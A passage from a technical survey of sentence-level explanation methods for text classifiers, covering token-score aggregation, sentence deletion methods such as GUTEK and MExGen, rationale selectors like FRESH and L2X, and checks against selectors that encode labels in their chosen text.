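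These results show that the extracted sentences contain the relevant information, but not that the original network relied on them, because the test used a different classifier. The method also needs a network with separate sentence vectors. BERT mixes information from the whole text at every layer, so later researchers had to find other ways to score sentences.

### Adding up token scores

The simplest indirect method is to add up the token scores in each sentence. Zafar and colleagues justify this for SHAP and Integrated Gradients because the token scores add up to the change in the class score from the empty text, so the sentence scores have the same total. Among gradient methods, they consider the sum valid only for those with this property, such as Integrated Gradients and Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the class score backwards through the network.

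The L2 norm of a plain gradient has no such total. It is also never negative, so every extra token raises the sentence's score. Saliency still beat Integrated Gradients on QUACKIE, so a sum without a clear meaning can work in practice.

Even SHAP values that add up to the correct total may be divided incorrectly between sentences. Suppose a class score rises from 0 to 1 only when three particular tokens are all present, two of them in one sentence and one in another. Each token has a Shapley value of 1/3, so adding the token values gives the sentences 2/3 and 1/3. If Shapley values are computed for whole sentences instead, each sentence gets 1/2, because both are equally necessary. Zafar and colleagues therefore rely on the assumption that features are independent, which connected text often violates.

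Other researchers use the maximum or the mean. *Making Document-Level Information Extraction Right for the Right Reasons* (Tang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) takes the mean of the absolute token scores, which ignores their signs. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a version for generated text that averages the influence of every token in one sentence on every token in another.

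The choice can change which sentence comes first. Suppose a token method explains the "negative" label of the example review with these invented scores:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Maximum | Mean | Mean of absolute scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: "The cast is excellent." | −0.01, −0.03, −0.01, −0.19 | −0.24 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| S2: "The plot makes no sense and drags for two hours." | Ten tokens at 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
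| S4: "Avoid it." | 0.12, 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The sum ranks S2 first because S2's ten small scores add up to more than S4's two larger ones. The maximum and the mean rank S4 first. The mean of absolute scores also ranks S4 first, but puts the praise in S1 above the complaint in S2.

Sentence length affects the ranking under each of these rules. If the token scores were pure noise, the highest-scoring word in the 22-word review would fall in S2 about 45% of the time and in S4 9% of the time, because S2 has ten words and S4 has two. The maximum therefore tends to favour long sentences, as does the sum when scores can't be negative. The mean favours neither long nor short sentences on average, but it varies more for short ones, so noise puts them at the top or bottom of the ranking more often.

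The effect of using maxima instead of sums depends on the method and the classifier. For Integrated Gradients, taking the maximum slightly improved the results on one QUACKIE classifier, as described earlier, but lowered the share of correct sentences on the other from 66.7% to 62.7%. On that second classifier, LIME with 100 samples scored almost the same with sums (58.0%) and maxima (57.9%). *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports similar overall trends for sums and maxima when the units were worked examples in a prompt. A benchmark that tries only one rule could still rank a method incorrectly.

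### Deleting whole sentences

Attribution methods can score sentences directly instead of combining token scores. Leave-one-out deletes one sentence at a time, and SHAP can treat each sentence as a single feature. The example review has only 16 combinations of sentences, so computing exact Shapley values takes 16 runs of the classifier, compared with about 4.2 million for tokens.

Rychener and colleagues introduced another direct method, GUTEK, which has three steps:

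1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Make altered texts by deleting sentences, starting with the texts that lose the fewest, and run the classifier on each one.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the classifier's output from which sentences are present. The coefficients are the sentence scores.

This resembles LIME, but GUTEK lists the smallest changes in order instead of drawing random masks. It doesn't weight the altered texts by similarity, because they are all close to the original.

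With a budget of ten altered texts, GUTEK would try all four ways to delete one sentence from the example review and all six ways to delete two. Suppose the probability of "negative" is 0.95 if either S2 or S4 is present and 0.20 if both are missing, while S1 and S3 have no effect. The methods then give these scores:

| Method | Runs | S2 | S4 | S1 and S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
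| GUTEK, ten altered texts | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Exact Shapley values | 16 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0 |

Leave-one-out misses both redundant complaints, while GUTEK finds them because one of its ten texts lacks both. Only the Shapley values add up to the full effect of 0.75.

GUTEK loses its advantage over leave-one-out when a text has more sentences than there are runs in the budget. For a 100-sentence article, GUTEK needs 100 runs to delete each sentence individually before it can try deleting pairs.

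*The Why Behind the Action* (2026) describes a different solution, for explaining AI agents' actions. It scores each sentence by adding two measurements: how much deleting the sentence weakens the model's support for the action, and how well the sentence supports the action when kept alone. In the example review, S2 and S4 would both score high on the second measurement. A sentence that matters only in combination with another could still score low on it.

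### Why delete sentences instead of words?

Rychener and colleagues give two reasons for working with sentences. The first is that a text still looks normal when a sentence is missing, but often doesn't when random words are missing. LIME-LLM also tries to avoid such broken text.

They tested this on 10,000 Wikipedia passages. From each passage they made two altered versions, one with a random sentence deleted and one with the same number of words deleted at random. BERT turned the originals and the altered versions into vectors. The researchers then measured the Wasserstein distance between each altered set and the originals, which is the smallest average distance that one set of vectors must move to match the other. The distance was 4.1 for deleted sentences and 8.6 for deleted words.

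In a second experiment, they deleted either one sentence or five words and trained a detector to tell the altered texts from the originals using only the texts' vectors. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the detector's accuracy on Wikipedia text for four language models.

| Language model | Five words deleted | One sentence deleted |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| DistilBERT | 0.79 | 0.56 |
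| RoBERTa | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| ELECTRA | 0.92 | 0.60 |

The passages averaged about 27 words per sentence, so deleting five words usually removed much less text than deleting a sentence, yet it was easier to detect. The pattern was similar on Amazon reviews, newspaper articles and Reddit comments. But with RoBERTa the detector still recognised a missing sentence 76% of the time on those three sources, so deleting sentences only partly solves the problem.

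Both experiments measure how much the vectors change, not how often a classifier makes errors. A classifier might still label a shifted vector correctly, though even a small shift could occasionally cause a mistake. The results suggest that deleting sentences is safer, but they don't show how much more accurate the explanations become.

The second reason is that there are far fewer ways to delete sentences than words. The passages averaged 137.7 words in 5.1 sentences, which gives about 2.8 × 10^41 subsets of words and 34 subsets of sentences. Twenty runs would cover 58% of the sentence subsets and almost none of the word subsets. This probably helps explain why GUTEK found the correct sentence far more often than LIME on QUACKIE with the same number of samples.

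### Agreement between models and between runs

Zafar and colleagues compared token and sentence explanations in three computational tests. They used four classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) and three datasets. The IMDB film reviews averaged 10 sentences, the medical abstracts 8 and the Wikipedia articles 117. The classifiers predicted a review's sentiment, a patient's condition or whether an article was promotional.

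The first test explains the same text using two classifiers that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. If the classifiers make the same predictions, their explanations should agree. The second test compares a trained classifier's explanations with those of an "untrained" one, which keeps the encoder that turns text into vectors but randomises the layers that turn those vectors into class scores. These explanations should differ. The third test runs SHAP ten times on the same classifier and text, and the results should be stable.

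All three tests use Jaccard overlap, which is the number of units in both explanations divided by the number in at least one. Identical selections score 1, and selections with nothing in common score 0. Each selection contained the top 25% of tokens or sentences. The table shows the difference between the median sentence overlap and the token overlap, in percentage points, as a range over the four classifiers.

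| Test | Better for sentences if | Film reviews | Medical abstracts | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two trained models, direct SHAP | Positive | +5 to +22 | +9 to +17 | −25 to −4 |
| Two trained models, indirect SHAP | Positive | −3 to +17 | −5 to +15 | −12 to +5 |
| Trained and untrained, direct SHAP | Negative | −17 to +14 | −17 to +2 | −44 to −6 |
| Trained and untrained, indirect SHAP | Negative | −12 to +13 | −10 to +4 | −12 to −3 |
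| Ten runs, direct SHAP | Positive | +62 to +67 | +25 to +65 | +12 to +36 |
| Ten runs, indirect SHAP | Positive | −5 to 0 | −2 to +13 | −17 to +8 |

With direct SHAP, sentence explanations did better in 8 of 12 cases on the first test and 10 of 12 on the second. All four exceptions on the first test were on Wikipedia. The results with Integrated Gradients were more mixed. Sentence explanations usually agreed more between trained models, but in 10 of 12 cases they also agreed more between trained and untrained models, which counts against them.

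The largest gains, in the ten-run test, depended on the direct route. Zafar and colleagues allowed SHAP 2,048 coalitions plus two for each unit. A ten-sentence review has only 1,024 possible coalitions, so this limit was high enough to cover them all. A 232-word review has about 7 × 10^69 combinations of words, far too many to cover, and adding up poorly estimated token scores doesn't remove the error. The direct route gained less on the Wikipedia articles, which fits this explanation because long articles have too many sentence combinations to cover.

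The first two tests are harder to interpret. Two classifiers can give the same labels for different reasons, and then faithful explanations should disagree. The medical classifiers gave the same label on only 80% to 91% of texts. One supposedly untrained Wikipedia classifier was right 94% of the time and gave the same label as its trained counterpart on 97% of articles. Five other random versions scored between 6% and 71%, so the 94% was mostly luck, but low overlap between the explanations is still a poor goal for that pair.

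### How much overlap comes from chance

Another problem is that Jaccard overlap behaves differently for a handful of sentences than for hundreds of tokens. If two explanations each select a random 25% of many tokens, they share about 1/16 of the tokens and together cover about 7/16, so the expected overlap is about 1/7, or 0.14.

In an eight-sentence abstract, 25% of the text is two sentences. Two random pairs of sentences have none in common 54% of the time, share one 43% of the time and are identical 4% of the time. The mean overlap is 0.18, but the median is 0. Comparing medians would therefore favour sentences by about 14 points on the untrained-model test even if every score were random. Several of the reported advantages on film reviews and medical abstracts are about this size.

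For BERT on film reviews, the trained and untrained models shared no top sentences in 49% of cases, compared with 8% for tokens. Chance alone could produce a gap like this. In a ten-sentence review, two random selections of two sentences each have no overlap 62% of the time, and two random selections of three have none 29% of the time.

Chance can't explain all the agreement between trained models. The top sentences of the two trained BERT classifiers were identical for 53% of reviews, while random selections of two sentences from ten would match only about 2% of the time. Token selections never matched exactly, but this is weak evidence of disagreement, because two explanations would have to agree on dozens of tokens to match.

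The Wikipedia results are less affected, since a quarter of 117 sentences is about 29 and the chance overlap is again close to 0.14. Direct SHAP had lower overlap for sentences on both Wikipedia tests, so sentences passed one test and failed the other. This is weak evidence that sentences are more robust in general. The comparison of the two SHAP routes over ten runs is more convincing because both routes select sentences.

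Zafar and colleagues also measured how much text they had to delete, starting with the most important units, before the label changed. For BERT on film reviews with SHAP, they had to delete 15% of the text using token scores, 61% using direct sentence scores and 68% using indirect ones. Sentences contain many words with little effect on the label, and deleting scattered words may also change the label by making the text incoherent. Direct scores required less deletion than indirect scores in all 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. This consistently supports direct scoring, although a method that scores sentences by deleting them has a natural advantage on this test.

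### Where sentences are the wrong unit

A sentence-level explanation of a one-sentence tweet can only highlight the whole tweet. Rychener and colleagues suggest that highlighting words may work better for such short texts, and that highlighting paragraphs may suit long texts whose sentences depend heavily on each other.

One brain scan report studied by Tang and colleagues describes severe damage to brain tissue in its first sentence and enlarged ventricles (fluid-filled spaces) in its second. Either finding is enough to infer "mass effect", a sign that something is pushing the brain out of place. Leave-one-out could therefore give both sentences a score near zero, as it did with the two complaints in the film review.

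The first sentence is also evidence for two other labels: that the findings affect both sides of the brain, and that the tissue has an increased signal on one type of scan. Highlighting the same sentence for all three doesn't show which words matter for each. The problem is worse for a review sentence such as "The cast is excellent but the plot makes no sense", because the praise and the complaint can cancel out and leave a score near zero.

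Evidence can also be split between two sentences, neither of which is enough alone. Tang and colleagues tested this on DocRED, where a classifier identifies the relationship between two people, places or other entities in a document. The classifier was 83.0% accurate with the full text. When they tested each sentence alone and kept the two that gave the most confident predictions, accuracy fell to 73.9%, so the sentences that produce confident predictions alone are not always the right ones to keep.

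One method ranks the sentences by token attribution and adds them one at a time until the classifier gives its original label with at least 80% of its original probability. This took only 1.42 sentences on average. The method guarantees that the selected sentences are enough to reproduce the prediction, but the classifier may have used others too.

The best unit of text can also depend on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes a comparison on 20 conversations involving AI agents. Attention-based scores worked better with sentences, probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths this out. Another method, AttnTrace, worked better with words. On one of the two datasets, using words raised the share of true sources it found by 0.28 but required far more runs.

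### From sentences down to phrases

One compromise is to score sentences first and break up only the important ones. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, do this with a method called MExGen. It explains summaries and answers written by language models, but the same approach would work for a classifier. The steps are:

1. Score every sentence by deleting text and measuring how the output changes.
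2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is −1 and the highest is 1.
3. Select the sentences that are both above a set threshold and among the top k.
4. Split those sentences into phrases or words, leave the others whole and score all the units again.

Leave-one-out takes five runs to score the four sentences of the example review. If MExGen then splits S2 into "The plot", "makes no sense", "and drags", and "for two hours", it has seven units to score. The total is at most 12 runs, compared with 23 for scoring every word. The reduction is much greater for long documents, where most sentences stay whole.

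MExGen can use three scoring methods: leave-one-out; C-LIME, a version of LIME that deletes only a few units at a time; and L-SHAP, which limits SHAP to combinations of nearby units. C-LIME typically runs the model five or ten times per unit, while standard LIME runs it thousands of times regardless of the text's length. Because the model's output is text, MExGen must convert it to a number. It can use the model's probability of writing the original answer or, if probabilities are unavailable, compare the new answer with the original.

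Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted up to 20% of the text in order of importance and measured how much the output changed. All three versions of MExGen beat Partition SHAP on seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset tested, and Partition SHAP scored higher on the other, 33.2 to 32.1. On news summaries by a model called DistilBART, for example, L-SHAP scored 13.8 and Partition SHAP 9.4. Leave-one-out was close behind the more complicated methods, at 13.1.

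This is good evidence for the complete method, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of moving from sentences to phrases, because Partition SHAP also calculates scores differently. C-LIME still did better than standard LIME when both used the same units and number of runs, so part of the gain comes from the scoring.

Starting with sentences can also miss evidence. If two sentences are redundant and the first stage gives both a low score, the second stage doesn't test the words in them. Rychener and colleagues add that a two-stage approach reduces the number of combinations to test, but deleting words in the second stage still produces unnatural text.

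*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng et al., 2025) lets users choose the units. People in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those from MExGen or Partition SHAP. However, choosing units by hand takes time, and it makes methods harder to compare fairly because two users may divide the same text differently.

### Sentence scores for language model outputs

Sentence-level methods can also explain which parts of a prompt influenced a chosen sentence in a language model's response. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, August 2026) compares a sentence version of LIME with a new method that, once trained, needs no further calls to the language model.

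Their version of LIME deletes whole sentences from the prompt instead of tokens and uses up to 1,000 altered prompts. When fitting its linear model, it gives a 15-sentence prompt a weight of 0.98 if one sentence is missing and 0.31 if seven are missing. If the language model's probabilities are unavailable, the method generates a new response to each altered prompt and measures how similar it is to the original sentence.

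The new method, ESCI, first trains a smaller network, called a surrogate, to stand in for the language model. The surrogate learns from 20,000 prompts and responses to assign each pair a number called an energy, which is low when the response fits the prompt. Training contrasts real pairs with mismatched ones, including fragments of prompts and responses, so the surrogate learns which sentences belong together.

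A second network, the interpreter, then learns to give each prompt sentence a value m_i between 0 and 1. Training minimises:

E(selected sentences, target) − E(remaining sentences, target) + λ × Σ m_i

The target is the response sentence to explain, and E is the energy. The first two terms favour a selection that fits the target and leaves behind sentences that don't. The last term keeps the selection small, and λ controls how strongly.

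Rezaee and colleagues tested the methods on short biographies that language models wrote from lists of facts. They asked the model for a new biography using only the selected facts, and another using only the remaining ones. The gap is how much better the first preserved the target sentence, so higher is better. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Measure | ESCI | LIME | Word matching | Random |
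|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical entailment | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.060 | −0.244 |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.240 | −0.107 |
| Probability of the original sentence | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.725 | −0.180 |

For the last measure, the researchers calculated the probability of the original sentence directly instead of generating a new biography. LIME beat ESCI on all three measures, as it did on another model, Gemma 2 9B. Word matching, which looks for shared words and similar spellings without using the model, had by far the largest gap on the last measure, probably because biographies often copy names and dates from the list.

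ESCI's main advantage is that it requires fewer model calls when there are many prompts to explain. LIME needs 1,000 calls for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences, so after 20 prompts it has used as many calls as ESCI has training examples (20,000). The advantage over leave-one-out is smaller, because leave-one-out needs only about 16 calls per prompt and reaches 20,000 after 1,250 prompts. On Llama, leave-one-out's entailment gap (0.123) was also slightly larger than ESCI's, although leave-one-out needs access to the model's probabilities.

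ESCI also depends on the surrogate having learned what the language model uses. A prompt sentence may fit a response well even if the model would have written the same response without it. LIME tests whether a sentence matters by deleting sentences from the prompt itself, while ESCI infers this from patterns across thousands of other prompts.

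## Models that select their own evidence

ESCI's interpreter network learns to pick out sentences, so it can explain a new prompt without deleting anything from it. Other researchers have built a similar network into the classification model itself. A selector first chooses part of the text, called the rationale, and a classifier then predicts the label from that part alone. This doesn't guarantee that the rationale is a faithful explanation, because the selector reads the whole text before choosing, and nothing explains how it chooses.

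### A selector and a classifier trained together

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built the model that many later selectors start from. For each word, the selector calculates a probability of keeping it. Random draws from these probabilities produce a mask z, in which z_t is 1 if word t stays and 0 if it goes. The classifier makes its prediction from the words that remain. The two networks train together to minimise the average of this loss over the possible masks:

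Loss = ‖prediction(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ × Σ z_t + λ₂ × Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

Here y is the correct answer, in this case one or more ratings between 0 and 1. The λ₁ term penalizes length by counting the words kept. The λ₂ term penalizes scattered selections by counting how often the mask switches between keeping and deleting words.

Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the rationales. In the example review, the penalty for keeping "makes no sense" would then be 3λ₁ for the words plus 4λ₁ for the two switches, or 7λ₁ in total. The penalty for keeping "plot", "sense" and "drags" would be 15λ₁, because three separate words need six switches. Training teaches the selector only which masks lead to a low loss, not which words people regard as evidence.

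The test used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. These ratings were so strongly correlated that the model could have confused one aspect with another, so Lei and colleagues trained it on reviews whose ratings were less correlated. They then tested it on 994 reviews in which people had marked the topic of each sentence. Of the words the model selected for appearance, 96.3% came from sentences about appearance. The equivalent figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A model that ranked words by attention scored 80.6% for appearance, 88.4% for smell and 65.3% for palate.

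These figures measure whether the selector found the right topic, which may not be very hard. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that a beer review often covers each aspect in a single sentence with a clear opinion, so a selector can find the right sentence by its vocabulary.

### Why training is unstable

A network normally learns from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A mask value is either 0 or 1, so it can't change slightly, and no useful gradient passes through it to the selector. Averaging the loss over every mask would solve this, but the 22-word example review has about 4.2 million masks.

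Lei and colleagues instead draw a few masks and estimate the gradient for the selector's weights θ as the average of:

loss(z) × ∂ log p(z | x) / ∂θ

Here p(z | x) is the probability that the selector draws mask z for text x. Gradient descent makes masks with a high loss less likely. The gradient estimate is noisy because it uses only a few masks, and each mask has a single loss that doesn't separate good word choices from bad ones. The classifier is also still learning, so if the selector starts by keeping useless words, the classifier learns little from them and gives the selector poor feedback.

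Some later selectors replace the random draw with a smooth approximation that lets gradients through. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023), for example, describes using a version called Gumbel-softmax. Training can still be unstable. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues trained a selector of this general type on news articles with five random seeds, and its F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.78. This selector and Lei and colleagues' selector both also tended to collapse into keeping the whole text or none of it.

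Selecting whole sentences should make training easier. The example review has four sentences, so there are only 15 ways to keep at least one of them, and a program could calculate the average loss exactly. A penalty for scattered picks is also less necessary, because each sentence can be read on its own. These advantages shrink for long documents.

### FRESH: separate training in three steps

Jain and colleagues avoid the problem by training the parts separately. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

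1. Train a classifier on full texts, then score the tokens of each text with any attribution method.
2. Cut out a snippet of fixed length. This can be the k highest-scoring tokens or the run of k consecutive tokens with the highest total.
3. Train a new classifier on the snippets alone, with the original labels.

A new text goes through the same scoring and cutting before the final classifier labels it. The attribution scores don't have to be faithful to the first classifier, because the explanation concerns the final one.

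The researchers scored tokens in two ways, with gradients and with BERT's attention weights. For comparison, they rebuilt Lei and colleagues' selector with BERT and cut its rationales to the same length. The table shows F1 for whichever way of cutting worked better, averaged over classes and five seeds.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues' selector | FRESH with gradients | FRESH with attention |
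|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Answers to reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

With the better scoring method, FRESH beat the older selector on four of the five tasks and came close on the fifth, news topics. Its results also usually varied less between seeds. On review sentences, the older selector's F1 ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 when it kept the top-k tokens, while FRESH with attention stayed between 0.80 and 0.82.

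Snippets can score highly without being well chosen. Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 long film reviews from extracts containing 30% of the text. People were right 92% of the time with consecutive text chosen by FRESH and 84% of the time with a random passage of the same length. These reviews average 728 tokens, so the extracts average more than 200, and a random passage that long usually reveals the reviewer's opinion.

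FRESH guarantees only that the final classifier used nothing outside the snippet. As Jain and colleagues acknowledge, it can't explain why the method chose that snippet or how the classifier used the words in it.

### How much FRESH depends on the attribution method

FRESH can use any attribution method, and the choice matters a great deal. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) compared five methods within FRESH, keeping the top-k tokens each time. The table shows F1 in percent when the attribution scores came from an ordinary BERT classifier.

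| Source of the token scores | SST, 20% kept | IMDB, 2% kept | Yelp, 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full text) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 96.9 |
| Attention times its gradient | 87.7 | 87.9 | 94.0 |
| DeepLift | 84.4 | 87.2 | 93.6 |
| Attention | 81.1 | 80.4 | 90.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 76.8 | 59.7 | 71.9 |
| Gradient times input | 76.3 | 59.8 | 70.5 |

DeepLift scores tokens by comparing the activity of the network's units on the text with their activity on a reference input. A typical IMDB review has 232 words, so 2% of it is about five words. Five words chosen by attention times its gradient predicted the label nearly as well as the full review, while five chosen by Integrated Gradients did only slightly better than guessing between the two labels.

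The final classifier is new, so its score measures how well the chosen words predict the correct label, not whether the original classifier relied on them. If the original classifier relied on odd words, a faithful explanation of it could do badly on this test. The result therefore doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients is less faithful.

Li and colleagues also introduced REGEX, a training method that makes the first classifier less sensitive to small changes in its input and trains its attention to match the attribution scores. With REGEX, FRESH based on attention times its gradient improved by one to two points on the three datasets above. Some gains were much larger when the test data came from a different source than the training data. For example, the score of a model trained on Yelp and tested on SST rose from 59.3 to 82.0.

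The REGEX results for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are harder to trust. The published scores for the two methods are identical in all 18 combinations of training and test data, which suggests a reporting error.

### Selectors for an existing classifier

A selector can also learn to explain a classifier that somebody else has already trained. L2X, short for "learning to explain", trains a selector to keep at most k units and a second network to predict the label from them. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write its objective as:

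maximise the average of log q(y | x ⊙ s)

Here s is the selector's mask, x ⊙ s is the masked text and q is the probability that the second network assigns to label y. If the aim is to explain an existing classifier, y has to be that classifier's prediction, not the correct label. The mask can select words or sentences, and researchers have used L2X to select important sentences. Once trained, the selector can explain a new text in one run, while LIME requires thousands of classifier runs.

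However, L2X runs a new network on the selected text rather than the existing classifier. If the new network succeeds, this shows that the classifier's label can be predicted from the extract, but not necessarily that the classifier used the extract to choose the label.

Other methods feed the selected text to the existing classifier, whose weights stay fixed. One comparison method in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) trains one selector to find text that raises the positive score and another to find text that raises the negative score. Training penalizes both selectors for choosing long or scattered text.

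*What You Read is What You Classify* (Berman, Merritt and colleagues, February 2026) presents a softer version. Its network, the Explainer, gives each token a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the token's embedding by it, so a value of 0.25 weakens a token without removing it. The loss has four parts. It rewards the classifier for being right on the masked input and for being maximally uncertain on the input under the inverted mask. It also penalises masks that cover too much or too little, and masks that give neighbouring tokens very different values.

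Although Berman and colleagues intend the method for text, they tested it on DNA sequences of about 250 tokens. The classifier had to identify the organism's superkingdom, phylum and genus. The table shows its accuracy, averaged over classes.

| Input | Superkingdom (4 classes) | Phylum (55) | Genus (1,878) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.1% | 97.4% | 71.7% |
| Soft mask | 98.4% | 95.5% | 69.9% |
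| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.4% | 52.6% | 40.9% |
| Inverse of the rounded mask | 44.9% | 26.2% | 4.9% |

The soft-mask results look excellent, but the average mask value was 0.73, so most of the sequence still reached the classifier. Rounding the mask is a stricter test, and it lowered performance by a further 22 to 43 percentage points. The kept tokens were far more useful than the deleted ones, partly because the mask kept about two-thirds of the tokens.

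The Explainer's clearest advantage is speed on large collections. Training took 15 hours and 40 minutes, and producing masks for 103,638 sequences took 20 minutes more. LIME needed 26 seconds per sequence for each of the three levels, so the Explainer takes less total time than LIME beyond about 2,200 explanations.

### When the selection gives away the label

The main failure of selectors is that they can predict the label themselves and encode it in their choice of text. For example, a selector that has learned to recognise negative film reviews could keep only the last word of every negative review and only the first word of every positive one. The rationale for the example review would then be "it", and the classifier could infer the label "negative" from the word's position. Its accuracy would be perfect. The loss would also be very low, because a one-word rationale is short and isn't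 scattered.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* calls this degeneration. The code could also be a full stop for positive reviews and a comma for negative ones. It can arise without anyone designing it, because joint training rewards any arrangement between the two networks that produces short rationales and correct labels.

Jethani and colleagues demonstrated the problem with L2X on images of handwritten digits. They let the selector keep a single pixel per image, and the second network still identified 96.0% of the digits. One pixel isn't enough to tell a 3 from an 8, but a selector that has already recognised the digit can convey it through the pixel's location.

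They also proved that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many units as classes, a selector with a length penalty does best by keeping at most one unit. Using sentences instead of words doesn't prevent this, because choosing one of four sentences is enough to signal four different labels, and a sentiment classifier usually needs only two.

The signal a selector passes on can look like real evidence. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a "dominant selector" that chooses a label based on one part of the text and passes on another part that leads to the same label. In one invented case, the selector classifies a product review containing both praise and criticism as positive and keeps only the word "nice". A reader would find this rationale convincing, but it hides how the selector weighed the praise against the criticism.

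A selector can also leave out text that determines which other evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may show whether to look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. The selector can use the troponin result to choose the relevant image, then pass on only that image. In a film review, the missing text might be a sentence explaining that all the complaints are about an earlier film.

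If a model's choice of extract encodes its verdict, training a new classifier on the extracts won't necessarily expose the problem, because the new classifier can learn the code too. FRESH trains its two classifiers separately, so it doesn't reward its scoring method for inventing a code. But the snippets still depend on a classifier that has read the whole text. With REGEX and DeepLift, FRESH scored 97.1 on Yelp using 10% of each review, while the REGEX classifier scored 96.1 using full reviews. Selecting snippets may have removed distracting text, or it may have revealed part of the first classifier's verdict.

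### Ways to prevent signalling

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that tries to predict the label from the text left behind. If L_p is the classifier's error on the rationale and L_c is the third network's error on the rest, the selector gets the penalty:

max(L_p − L_c + h, 0)

The penalty is zero only when the leftover text is worse for prediction than the rationale by at least a margin h. Keeping only "it" from the example review would therefore incur the penalty, because the leftover text given to the third network would still contain both complaints.

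In one negative beer review, the selector of Lei and colleagues kept "really cloudy lots", "yellow" and two instances of "no". The version with the third network kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". This version requires training another network, and the competition between networks can be hard to stabilise. Long reviews are also a problem, because the selector has to include nearly every complaint even if one would be enough.

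Jethani and colleagues propose a different check, EVAL-X, which trains an evaluator to predict labels from randomly masked inputs, where each unit has a 50% chance of being kept. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can't learn to infer the label from which units were kept. If a selector's extracts work well with its own classifier but badly with EVAL-X, the selector is probably encoding the label in its choice of units. A related method, REAL-X, uses this kind of evaluator to train the selector.

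EVAL-X requires an extra model, the evaluator, which may be unreliable on very short extracts. A random mask keeps only one particular word of the 22-word review about once in 4.2 million draws, so the evaluator would almost never train on such input. With four sentences, each combination comes up once in 16 draws on average. This is a practical reason to use sentences rather than words, although Jethani and colleagues tested their methods on artificial data, digits and chest X-rays, not on text.

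### Comparing selectors with attribution methods

Neither FRESH nor the selector of Lei and colleagues fits a benchmark built around one fixed classifier, because each explains its own classifier. Suppose the benchmark's BERT classifier relies on S2 of the example review, while the final classifier in FRESH receives only S4. SHAP could highlight S2 for BERT, FRESH could present S4 as the basis of its own prediction, and both explanations would be correct.

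Deleting S4 from BERT's input would then be an unfair test of FRESH. Comparing accuracy on FRESH snippets with SHAP's sufficiency would also be misleading, because FRESH's classifier is trained on snippets, while SHAP's sufficiency is measured on a classifier trained on full texts. Several methods avoid this problem, but each has a drawback.

| Solution | What it makes comparable | Cost |
|---|---|---|
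| Train the selector to explain the benchmark's classifier | All methods explain the same predictions | The selector needs new training for each classifier, which must also handle incomplete texts unlike its training data |
| Apply attribution methods to the selector's classifier | All methods explain the same classifier | The scores cover only the extract and can't explain why the selector left out the rest |
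| Train a new classifier on each method's extracts | Any method can take part | It measures information about the label, not faithfulness, and the new classifier can learn a code |
| Give all extracts to an evaluator like EVAL-X | Any method can take part, and signalling is harder | It needs another model and still doesn't show what the benchmark's classifier used |
| Compare all extracts with evidence marked by people | No shared classifier is necessary | It measures only plausibility |

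The first solution best fits the purpose of a faithfulness benchmark. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* also uses the same network design and the same form of length and scatter penalties for the selectors it compares, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in results to the training method. Extracts should be equal in length too, as in the FRESH comparison, because a longer extract usually contains more evidence.

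### Asking a language model for its evidence

A prompted language model can act as a selector without special training. The user asks it to classify a text and then copy out the parts that support the answer. Researchers call the copied text an extractive self-explanation. Unlike FRESH, this method does not guarantee that the label depends on the quoted words, because the model has the whole text available when it chooses the label.

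*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) compares LLMs' explanations of their own decisions with those of people, who can give convincing reasons for choices that an experimenter has secretly altered. A plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence of what caused a decision. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, also doubt that self-explanations are faithful but argue that they can still help people decide what to do.

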